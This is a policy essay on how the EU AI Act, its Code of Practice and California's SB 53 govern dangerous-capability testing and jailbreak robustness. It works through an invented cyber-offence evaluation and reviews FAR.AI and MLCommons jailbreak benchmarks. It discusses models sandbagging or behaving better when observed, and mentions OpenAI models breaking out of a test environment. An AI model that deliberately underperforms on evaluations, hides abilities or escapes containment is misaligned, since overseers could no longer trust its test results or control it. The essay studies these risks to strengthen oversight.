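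One objection to SB 53 is that a developer can promise very little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically asks companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". It may even discourage precise commitments, because they are easier to breach than vague ones. Gallagher cites Anthropic as an example. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy the law, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

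Disclosure at least lets the public see a weak framework and compare it with a competitor's. The ban on misleading statements also covers what a company says about catastrophic risk outside its official framework, so a voluntary policy has some legal weight. But these protections help only if customers, investors or legislators react to what they read. A company under strong competitive pressure may accept some embarrassment, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size.

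Strict thresholds can bias the tests that are supposed to trigger them, whether a company or a legislature sets the thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold would have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. If the rules are strict, someone other than the developer probably needs to do some of the testing.

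Gallagher concludes that audits alone would not be enough, since an auditor who checks a company against a framework with little substance will find that it complied. The essay points to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop methods for achieving them. No such body exists yet, but the Code is a partial substitute. It specifies the form that tiers must take and ties the quality of testing to the state of the art, so the minimum should rise as the best companies improve. It lets each signatory decide how much risk is acceptable.

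California could adopt the less contentious part of this without deciding how safe a model must be. It could require developers to set measurable thresholds in their frameworks and to publish any clarification of an unclear rule before the release that depends on it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the first requirement would have exposed the difficulty with long-range autonomy, and the second would have forced OpenAI to state its interpretation before the release.

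OpenAI wants California to add duties to its law that developers could not meet simply by publishing a plan. Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company asked in August 2026 for amendments requiring developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI made the request after its own models had broken out of a test environment.

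## Running adversarial tests of what a model can do

The AI Act's duty to test is in a single clause, Article 55(1)(a), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces in full. The provider must evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks, so a red team that looks only for rude or embarrassing answers would not satisfy the clause.

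Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model, particularly before first placing it on the market, and may use internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties of their own. The text of the Act therefore allows a provider to use only its own staff, although the Code normally calls for outside evaluators as well.

Annex XI lists what the provider's technical documentation must contain. *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the law firm CMS, quotes the item on testing, which calls for a detailed description, "where applicable", of the measures for internal or external adversarial testing and of adaptations such as fine-tuning. A provider has little basis for leaving out the testing as not "applicable", because Article 55 makes it compulsory for these models.

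A written record of a model's failures can also hurt the company that keeps it. CMS warns that if red-teamers find harmful outputs and the company releases the model anyway, that knowledge may count towards a finding that the product is defective under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Claimants may ask for the test records, and it is uncertain whether legal privilege would protect them. Companies therefore have some reason to record less of what they find, but a provider of a model with systemic risk would breach the AI Act by keeping no records.

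### From scenarios to test methods

The Act contains no further instructions on how to test. When the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appeared in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account yet of what the EU expects. Under the Code, signatories begin with risk scenarios, which describe how a model might lead to a particular harm. A useful scenario identifies the attackers, their skills and the help they would need from the model.

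Signatories decide how many scenarios to use and how detailed to make them; the Code requires only that both be appropriate. Their choice strongly affects the later testing, because testers must match the skill of the attackers in the scenarios. A company that considers only unskilled amateurs will test its model less thoroughly than one that considers an experienced criminal group.

The signatory then gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, research literature and interviews with specialists. It uses this to work out the steps by which the harm could occur, and to design its evaluations. Measure 3.2 gives examples of methods, which differ in what they can establish:

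- Question sets and benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat. They measure what a model knows, but reveal much less about whether it can carry out a plan.
- In task-based evaluations and simulations, the model has to do the work itself in an artificial setting, such as a mock company network.
- Red-teamers look for failures that nobody listed in advance.
- Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who do not, as both groups attempt the same task. They come closest to measuring how much a model would help an attacker, but they are slow and expensive.
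- Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait, such as hiding their abilities, so that they can study it or check whether their tests detect it.
- Proxy evaluations use a harmless substitute where the real material is classified.

A signatory does not have to use every method, but it must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, because a fixed test can find only what its designers thought to look for. It may use a less advanced method if that is enough to rule out the risk conclusively. For example, a developer whose model cannot answer basic questions about viruses probably does not need to run a laboratory study with human volunteers.

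The evaluations must cover a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. For weapons and cyber offence, capability usually matters most because a human attacker supplies the intention. For loss of control, a developer needs to know whether a model could disable its monitoring and whether it would try.

### What makes an evaluation sound

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires every evaluation in a full risk assessment to have three qualities. The first is internal validity, which means that the result is accurate for the test setting. Too few tasks, biased graders, or a model that saw the answers during training can all undermine it. To prevent the last problem, test designers often put a unique code, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can find them and exclude them from training data.

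External validity means that the result is a good guide to how the model will behave outside the test. Signatories can support it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world and by using varied environments. Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Signatories can show this by having an independent party repeat the evaluation, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of the code and data to check that the results are reproducible.

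Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed the same three qualities, plus portability, for evaluations under the AI Act. They wrote that no standards existed at the time to promote the quality or legitimacy of such evaluations.

It is hard to achieve all three at once. Anyone can repeat a set of multiple-choice questions, but the score may predict little about a real attack. A month of work by skilled red-teamers is far more realistic, but no second team could repeat it exactly. A developer therefore needs both kinds of evidence, and can check them against what happens after release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office explained to signatories how data on a model's actual use can complement pre-release evaluations.

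### Bringing out the model's full capability

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation to reduce this uncertainty. Signatories must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in their scenarios. They must also test the model the way they expect people to use it, including with the same tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, run programs and try again). If customers will be able to connect the model to a programming environment, testing it only in a plain chat window is not enough.

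Developers can raise a model's performance by rewriting instructions, allowing more computing time for each answer, adding tools or fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, compared what eight developers reported with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the institute recorded flexible limits on the length of the model's work in cyber evaluations and "pass@5" results in some weapons evaluations.

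Pass@5 counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of five attempts. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of solving the task is

1 − (1 − p)^5

A model that succeeds 20% of the time on a single attempt would score about 67% on pass@5. Pass@5 is the better measure when an attacker can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, because the attacker needs only one success. If the first failure would raise an alarm, the single-attempt rate is more informative.

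Elicitation also requires qualified evaluators and enough time. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, three years of work in the field, or having designed a widely used evaluation. The team must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, often a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse instructions. The signatory must also provide enough computing power and engineers who can find the software faults and refusals that artificially lower scores.

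The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods, but sets no fixed minimum. The period covers designing or adapting the tests, fixing faults in them, running them and analysing the results. That is demanding for a company that releases models often. If a developer released a substantially new model every two months and spent 20 business days on each evaluation, its evaluators would spend nearly half their working days on this work. Companies under pressure to release will be tempted to count the days generously, for instance by including work on an early version that differs from the one they release.

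### A cyber-offence evaluation from start to finish

Cedar, the invented company with duties in both systems, can illustrate the whole procedure. All the figures in this example are invented too.

Cedar imagines a criminal group of five people with ordinary computing skills that wants to shut down a regional electricity supplier and demand a ransom. Cedar interviews specialists and studies past incidents to learn where such groups usually fail. The specialists identify two stages of an attack where the criminals would probably need expert help, and Cedar focuses its tests on those stages.

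Cedar's team builds 200 tasks in mock networks isolated from real ones. A program checks whether the model reached each task's goal, so no human has to judge a persuasive but useless answer. To provide a human baseline, experienced security professionals attempt the same tasks and solve 70% of them within a day. Separately, several specialists spend two weeks on open-ended testing.

Cedar's framework already sets the tier at 60% of the tasks and the safety margin at 10 percentage points, so any score of 50% or more counts as reaching the tier. Fixing these numbers before the first run prevents the company from changing them after it sees the result.

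**Elicitation.** The team runs the tasks four times and keeps each improvement for the next run.

| Run | What the team changed | Tasks solved (of 200) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version planned for release, one attempt per task | 44 | 22% |
| 2 | Version without trained refusals | 66 | 33% |
| 3 | Faults in the test software repaired, better tools, more computing time | 86 | 43% |
| 4 | Up to five attempts per task | 104 | 52% |

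If Cedar had stopped after the first run, it would have reported a model far below the tier. The final score falls within the safety margin because the team removed obstacles that a determined attacker might also remove, not because the model learned any hacking between the first run and the fourth. Five attempts are appropriate here because the scenario assumes that the group can try again undetected. Without that assumption, Cedar would have to justify using the fourth run instead of the third.

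**Statistical uncertainty.** If the 200 tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, the standard error of the final score is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.035

This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 59%. With only 50 tasks and the same score, the interval would be about 38% to 66%, and Cedar could not tell whether the model was well below the tier or already above it. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for unrealistic tasks or elicitation methods the team did not think of.

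**Awareness of the test.** Cedar then reads a sample of the model's written reasoning and finds occasional remarks that the network looks artificial. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code treats sandbagging as a form of deception and requires signatories to minimise the risk of it.

Suppose the model recognises one task in five, whatever the difficulty, and fails all of those on purpose. Its observed score is then 0.8 times its true score, so an observed 52% corresponds to a true 65%, which is above the tier. Cedar still reaches the right decision, because 52% falls within its margin. But if the observed score had been 48%, the true score would have been 60%, and Cedar would have wrongly concluded that the model had not reached the tier.

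Cedar can compare the model's results on tasks where its output mentions a test with its results on the other tasks. This is weak evidence on its own, because the harder tasks may also look more artificial. A better check is to make the same tasks look more realistic and rerun them. The team can also fine-tune a copy of the model on solved examples, which may bring out an ability the model had been withholding. None of these checks is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

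Awareness of being tested can also mislead testers about a model's propensities. A model that detects it is being observed may behave better during the test than afterwards. Testers looking for sabotage or deception would then underestimate how inclined the model is to do either, even if they had measured its abilities correctly.

**Estimate and record.** Cedar still has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, because a score of 52% does not mean that an attack has a 52% chance of success. The estimate takes into account how many such groups exist and how well electricity suppliers defend themselves. The Code allows Cedar to express it in words, for example "unlikely" combined with "high impact". This step depends more on judgment than any other, so a reader should be more sceptical of the estimate than of the score.

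Cedar documents the scenario, the tasks, the scoring, all four runs, the human comparison and the checks for sandbagging. It also records that the mock networks had no live defenders, which probably made the tasks easier than a real attack. Cedar must keep the detailed description available to the AI Office for at least 10 years after the model's release. Because the model has reached the tier, Cedar must now show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release, which requires a separate set of tests.

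### Testing without a standard

Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols", but Cedar had to design its own. Article 40, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), requires the Commission to request harmonised standards for the duties of model providers "as applicable". According to the European Commission's general FAQ, the standards now in preparation focus on high-risk AI systems. They cover ten subjects, including robustness and cybersecurity, but not the evaluation of general-purpose models for systemic risk.

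Even this work has been slow. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European standards bodies responsible, adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The measures included a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. In July 2026 the two bodies adopted EN 18286, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. This standard covers a company's quality management and provides no way to measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can attack a power grid.

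The Commission has chosen to try out the Code before it launches technical standards for general-purpose models, as MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported. As of late 2026, there appears to be no harmonised standard that a provider could use to show compliance with Article 55(1)(a).

The Code is the main substitute, though it describes the qualities of a good evaluation and leaves the choice of tests to the signatory. Some common methods are emerging elsewhere. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) cites an international network through which public bodies from the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and other countries coordinate their evaluation methods. It also cites AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers twelve categories of hazard. AILuminate is standardised, but it grades a model's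 responses to hazardous requests. This is useful for judging the model's ordinary behaviour, but much less useful for finding the most a skilled attacker could get out of it.

The EU may also issue official advice. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had mentioned guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. The AI Office is also seeking expert advice on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Neither gives providers a protocol they can follow today.

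Without a common protocol, scores from different companies are almost impossible to compare. Cedar's model solved 52% of Cedar's tasks. If Alder, another invented company, reported 30% on its own tasks, its model might be less capable, its tasks might be harder, or its elicitation might be worse. The AI Office could compare the models by running the same test on both, but a customer or journalist could not.

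### Whether "state of the art" is too vague to enforce

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office has to enforce the law using definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. In her view, nobody holds providers accountable for these decisions or requires them to disclose that they are decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

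Her criticism is only partly right for signatories of the Code. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of their key decisions in assessing risk and, if they rely on a particular state-of-the-art method, their reasons for choosing it. The AI Office can ask for both, but the public cannot. Providers that have not signed the Code have made no such commitment.

The Code also defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice", which is what providers of these models accept as the best available methods. A signatory therefore cannot defend a poor evaluation by showing that its competitors' evaluations are just as poor. The definition leaves open who decides where the forefront is, and specialists disagree on many questions about AI testing.

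Defenders of the flexible wording reply that a fixed test would soon be obsolete. Any tests named in the Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have predated ChatGPT. A published test also becomes less useful over time, because models eventually all score close to 100% and developers may train on the questions, by accident or on purpose. Article 55 asks for protocols that are both standardised and state of the art, and even these two requirements can conflict. A protocol usually becomes standard only after people have used it for a while, and by then the best researchers may be using newer methods.

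This is a convincing reason to keep individual tests out of legislation, but a much weaker reason to have no official tests at all. The AI Office could publish a list of reference evaluations, keep some of the tasks secret and replace them every six months. Providers would still have to do their own testing, but their results would have at least one common point of comparison.

Until then, the rule will be easier to enforce against careless testing than against testing that is merely too lenient. If a provider tested only the version that refuses, or gave its testers only three days, the AI Office could point to a specific departure from the Code or from ordinary scientific practice. A provider that elicits its model's capabilities competently but chooses convenient scenarios and tasks is much harder to challenge. The Office would need specialists who could explain why a different scenario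 was more realistic, and preferably its own evaluation results.

### California prescribes no method

SB 53 prescribes no test method and requires a large frontier developer only to follow the approach in its own published framework. Cedar might not need its cyber evaluation for California, because the statute probably does not cover attacks that human criminals direct. But a developer can make the Code's methods binding in California by adopting them in its framework there. If Cedar uses one framework for both regimes and promises testers 20 business days and a version of the model without refusals, breaking either promise would violate SB 53. In the EU, the same failure would breach a voluntary commitment, and the AI Office would still have to show that Cedar's testing fell short of Article 55.

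## Testing whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks

Cedar's hacking test showed that its model had reached a danger tier the company itself had defined, so Cedar must now test whether jailbreaks can get past the model's safeguards. Neither the EU nor California bans a model because people can jailbreak it, and neither sets a minimum level of resistance. Each developer decides how much resistance is enough, and a signatory of the Code must also justify that decision to the AI Office.

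### From recital 115 to the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing and the mitigation of systemic risks, but doesn't mention jailbreaks. Recital 115, which explains the cybersecurity duty, lists leaks, cyberattacks, model theft and the circumvention of safety measures among the dangers that providers should consider. Jailbreaking is a form of circumvention, but a recital creates no duty.

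The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* cites recital 115 as a basis for its commitment on cybersecurity, but deals with jailbreaks in its commitment on safety. A signatory's cybersecurity commitment for a model ends once it publishes the weights, and never applies to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. The safety commitment has neither exception, so the rule on jailbreaks still applies after a company publishes a model's weights.

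Measure 5.1 of the Code requires appropriate safeguards, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to weaken its safeguards. The signatory must also consider how it releases and distributes the model. For example, a safeguard that works well when the model is available to 200 vetted customers may be far too weak if 200 million anonymous customers can use it.

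Two appendices add to this. Appendix 1.3.3 lists vulnerability to the "adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of systemic risk. A signatory therefore has to consider the problem when it identifies its risks, before it chooses any safeguards. Appendix 3.3 covers the tests themselves. Using at least state-of-the-art techniques, the signatory must take into account:

- how far the safeguards work as planned;
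- how far anyone has circumvented, disabled or subverted them;
- how likely their effectiveness is to change in the future.

A filter that stops every known jailbreak in March may fail in June because someone has published a new one. The safety margin must therefore allow for failures after the test.

The Code sets a relative standard for "sufficiently robust" rather than a numerical one, since appropriate safeguards will often have to match the state of the art. A signatory will struggle to call its safeguards sufficient if two competitors with equally capable models have much stronger ones. Public comparisons between models can therefore serve as evidence, even though no law refers to them.

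The Code suggests bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws) and monitoring of public forums as ways to learn about new problems after release. A serious new jailbreak, unlike one that unlocks only a few harmless answers, can oblige the signatory to update its Model Report, or even to restrict or withdraw the model.

### When the case for release depends on safeguards

Under Appendix 3.3, the breadth and depth of testing depend on how much the decision to accept the risk relies on particular safeguards. If another developer's fully elicited model solved only 5% of Cedar's hacking tasks, it would remain far below the tier even if every safeguard failed, so a modest check would be enough. Cedar's model solves 52% without safeguards, and Cedar can justify the release only by showing that the safeguards work, so it has to test them at least as seriously as it tested the model's ability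 to hack.

In the same invented example, Cedar tests its safeguards on the 104 tasks that the unrestricted model solved, because failure on a task the model couldn't do anyway isn't evidence that a safeguard works. Cedar has trained the model to refuse, and a separate program screens requests and answers.

| Condition | Tasks completed (of 104) |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 104 |
| Trained refusals only, against known jailbreaks | 71 |
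| Refusals and screening, against known jailbreaks | 6 |
| Refusals and screening, against specialists with four weeks to find new jailbreaks | 19 |

The second row shows that refusals alone offer little protection. Cedar's case depends on the screening program, so its testers should concentrate on that and also check whether one trick defeats both safeguards. If each safeguard stopped 90% of attacks independently of the other, 1% would get through. But a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the screening program, so the actual share could be higher.

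Cedar's decision depends on the last row, because the specialists adapted their methods to the safeguards, as a determined attacker would. They got 19 of the original 200 tasks past the safeguards, or 9.5%, far below the 50% that Cedar treats as reaching the tier. But Cedar also has to examine which tasks got through. If they cover the two stages where the criminals in its scenario need expert help, the safeguards have failed where they matter most.

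### Models with public weights

A company that hosts its own model can screen requests, suspend accounts and quickly repair a safeguard. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot do any of this for copies that other people run, and it cannot recall those copies.

Measure 5.1 also applies to such a model but is much harder to satisfy, because the signatory must consider its release strategy and the possibility of fine-tuning attacks. If Cedar planned to publish its weights, the results for the screening program would be irrelevant. Cedar would have to assume that attackers could use something close to the unrestricted model, which reached the tier.

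Cedar would then have two main options. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns the most harmful skills, and test whether an attacker could restore those skills by fine-tuning. Or it could keep the weights private at first and offer supervised access, which the Code lists among its examples of safeguards. Delay would give Cedar time to learn how people use the model and give possible victims time to improve their defences, but it wouldn't make the weights themselves any safer to publish.

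The Code therefore comes close to ruling out public weights for a sufficiently dangerous model, although not explicitly. This stricter treatment follows from developers' weaker control over models with public weights, though supporters of open models may reasonably object that it burdens them more than their competitors. It matters only for models that are dangerous without safeguards, since developers can publish the weights of other models without having to show that their refusals are robust.

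### Why a jailbreak is rarely a reportable incident in California

SB 53's provisions on frameworks and incidents do not mention jailbreaks, and the law leaves it to each developer's own framework to address them. If Cedar promised that its staff would attack the safeguards for one week before each release, no California official could use the statute to require a second week.

If someone posts a universal jailbreak for Cedar's model and thousands of people try it, Cedar must report this to Cal OES only if it is a critical safety incident. The California Legislature defined four kinds of event as critical safety incidents, and a jailbreak alone normally fits none of them.

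| Critical safety incident | Why a jailbreak alone normally falls outside |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of model weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | The user sends the model text and never touches the weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | The jailbreak creates a danger, but no harm has occurred |
| Loss of control of the model, causing death or bodily injury | Nobody has suffered an injury, and the model is following a user's instructions |
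| The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | A person has tricked the model, and the model has not tried to deceive Cedar |

Only the fourth kind requires no harm. A jailbreak could lead to it if the model then began to hide its activities from Cedar's monitoring, although the definition excludes such behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If someone used the jailbreak to build a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, the harm would fall under the second kind.

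The definition of "catastrophic risk" narrows the law further. A jailbreak that yields only textbook chemistry doesn't count, and one that helps a gang hack a hospital may fall outside Cal OES's remit because humans direct the attack.

After the jailbreak appears, Cedar must still keep any promise in its framework, such as a repair within ten days. It also risks breaking the ban on misleading statements if it knows that a universal jailbreak works but keeps telling customers that nobody can get help with weapons from its model.

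### FAR.AI's comparison of leading models

In July 2026 the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI compared the safeguards of leading models that developers host themselves (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers started from a library of 67 jailbreak techniques, most of which they adapted from public sources. The techniques combine into more than 100 million variants, and the researchers tried 1,000 at random on each model, plus another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

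Timm and colleagues tested these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological or nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that specialists had reviewed, and half were requests whose harmful purpose was obvious. Running every combination would have cost too much, so they tested in stages. An attack had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, before they tried it on all 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

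| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded no universal jailbreaks, so the difference between companies was not limited to one release. Results also varied between models from the same company. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 yielded at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. A developer that had worked on biology and retested only that domain would have reported clear progress and missed the lack of improvement in the others.

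The dollar figures cover the cost of using the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. When the researchers varied the assumptions behind their more detailed cost estimates, the amounts changed but the ranking stayed the same.

The researchers checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 responses. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the true successes. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 75% of requests would score about 58%, and it would have to work on about 98% to reach the 75% threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The judge's errors are less likely to explain the zeros for the other two companies, because the human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in a random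 sample of 200 responses from GPT-5.5 and the earlier Claude Opus 4.7.

Other limits apply to every model in the comparison. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, although they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They tested only chat responses, not models using tools. They checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so an answer counted as a successful jailbreak may contain instructions that would fail in a laboratory.

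In the EU, the signatories Google and xAI have both promised sufficiently robust safeguards for their models with systemic risk. FAR.AI's findings raise the question of whether they kept that promise, but don't prove that either company broke it. A company could argue that its model is not capable enough for the safeguards to matter, or that it has since repaired them. It would struggle to argue that better safeguards were unavailable, because two competitors were already using them.

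### What a thousand failures prove

A result of zero needs careful reading. Let p be the chance that a randomly drawn attack is a universal jailbreak. If the draws are independent, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

With 95% confidence, then, at most about 0.3% of random attempts would succeed. This bound follows from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n failures and no successes. Someone trying at random would need at least about 333 attempts (1/0.003) on average for each success. The true success rate may be far lower, or zero.

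Such a bound is useful when a developer combines safeguards. If Cedar had the same result and suspended an account after 20 failed attempts, an attacker searching at random would need at least 17 accounts on average. Account checks can make getting that many slow and expensive. But the bound is less reassuring when many people attack at once. Ten thousand random attempts at a rate of 0.3% would produce about 30 successes, and if one person shares a universal jailbreak, others can use it without searching for their own.

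The assumption behind the calculation doesn't hold for skilled attackers, who don't draw at random. The expert's success rate was about 26 times the random rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 12 times on Grok 4.5. If an expert had the same 26-fold advantage against a model with a random rate of 0.3%, about one attempt in 13 would succeed. The expert failed 500 times on each of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is direct evidence against so high a rate for those two models. But those attempts came from one person, who had fixed them in advance and reused favoured ingredients, so they aren't 500 independent trials.

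A real attacker also learns from each failure, so the tenth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. The calculation leaves out attackers who invent techniques missing from FAR.AI's library. Timm and colleagues apply the rule of three to costs as well. Where they found no universal jailbreak, they report that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists. That figure depends on modeling the search as random, and a gifted attacker might find one in an afternoon.

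Random testing is still worth doing because a cheap automated search can show a developer where its specialists should focus. Across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini, ranking by random success rate gave nearly the same order as ranking by expert success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

### How much safety falls under attack

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, measures how much worse a model behaves under attack than in ordinary use. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with public weights on 264 hazardous prompts, 24 in each of eleven categories such as violent crime, hate and weapons of mass harm. They gave each model every prompt, first in plain form and then inside known jailbreaks. The benchmark uses twelve attacks, but the researchers excluded one from the results because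 their evaluator could not handle it.

Their main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain prompts − share of safe responses under attack

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with plain prompts to 18.65% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero if all eight models count equally. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than with plain prompts.

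A negative gap may mean that a model resists attacks well, but it may also mean that the model did not understand the disguised request, or that it refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asked for. Maple and colleagues therefore advise reading safety scores together with capability scores, since a model that never does anything useful would also score as safe. The gap alone also doesn't show how often a model responds unsafely. A model that gives 40% unsafe responses with or without a jailbreak has a gap of zero, but it is clearly less safe than one that goes from 1% to 6%, a gap of five points.

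The 11% baseline can't be generalized to ordinary conversations either. The researchers chose only prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of twelve models in a preliminary test. This gave them requests with a real hazard but made the sample unusual.

Maple and colleagues present the release partly as a study of how to build such a benchmark, and they disclose its errors. Their automated judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe, and the error rate remained above the target. They withheld the breakdown of each model's results by hazard because they couldn't yet provide adequate margins of error. After running the tests, they also found that one of the eight models had helped generate one of the attacks, which may have made that model look weaker than it is.

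For European purposes, the benchmark's largest gap is that it does not test attacks that modify public weights. The researchers attacked the models only through single text prompts, which is a sensible limit for a first version, but a person who downloads a model can retrain it. A good score would help a signatory show that its model resists jailbreaking, but would be almost no evidence that it resists the fine-tuning attacks that Measure 5.1 also mentions.

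FAR.AI's zeros can't be compared directly with MLCommons's percentages. FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across most requests in a severe domain, while MLCommons counted individual unsafe answers, including answers about defamation and copyright. A model might give unsafe answers to 10% of attacked prompts and still have no universal jailbreak.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

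The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also helped test Claude Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards by the Institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams, and reports that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This account carries less weight than a report from the Institute would, because it is the developer's description of other people's work and gives no success rates or details of the test conditions. It is consistent with FAR.AI's later result.

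Anthropic published the statement because the tests had not settled whether the safeguards could withstand jailbreaks. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. The order was an export control directive that cited national security authorities and was unrelated to the AI Act or SB 53. The government's letter gave no specific details, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5.

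Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had identified a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. By the week of 13 July, FAR.AI was able to test Fable 5 through Anthropic's paid interface.

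The government may have had reasons that Anthropic didn't know about. But if the company's understanding was correct, a single limited jailbreak was enough to take a leading model off the market temporarily. The Code would have required a more gradual judgment, in which Anthropic, as a signatory, assessed whether the jailbreak undermined its case that the risk was acceptable. A technique that adds nothing to what other models offer probably would not have undermined that case.

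### Whether regulators should set a minimum score

The phrase "sufficiently robust" is too vague to help a regulator much when a developer insists that weak safeguards are good enough. A numerical threshold would be clearer. For example, the AI Office could treat safeguards as inadequate if more than 1% of attacks drawn at random from an official library were universal jailbreaks. On FAR.AI's figures, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail and the other two flagship models would pass.

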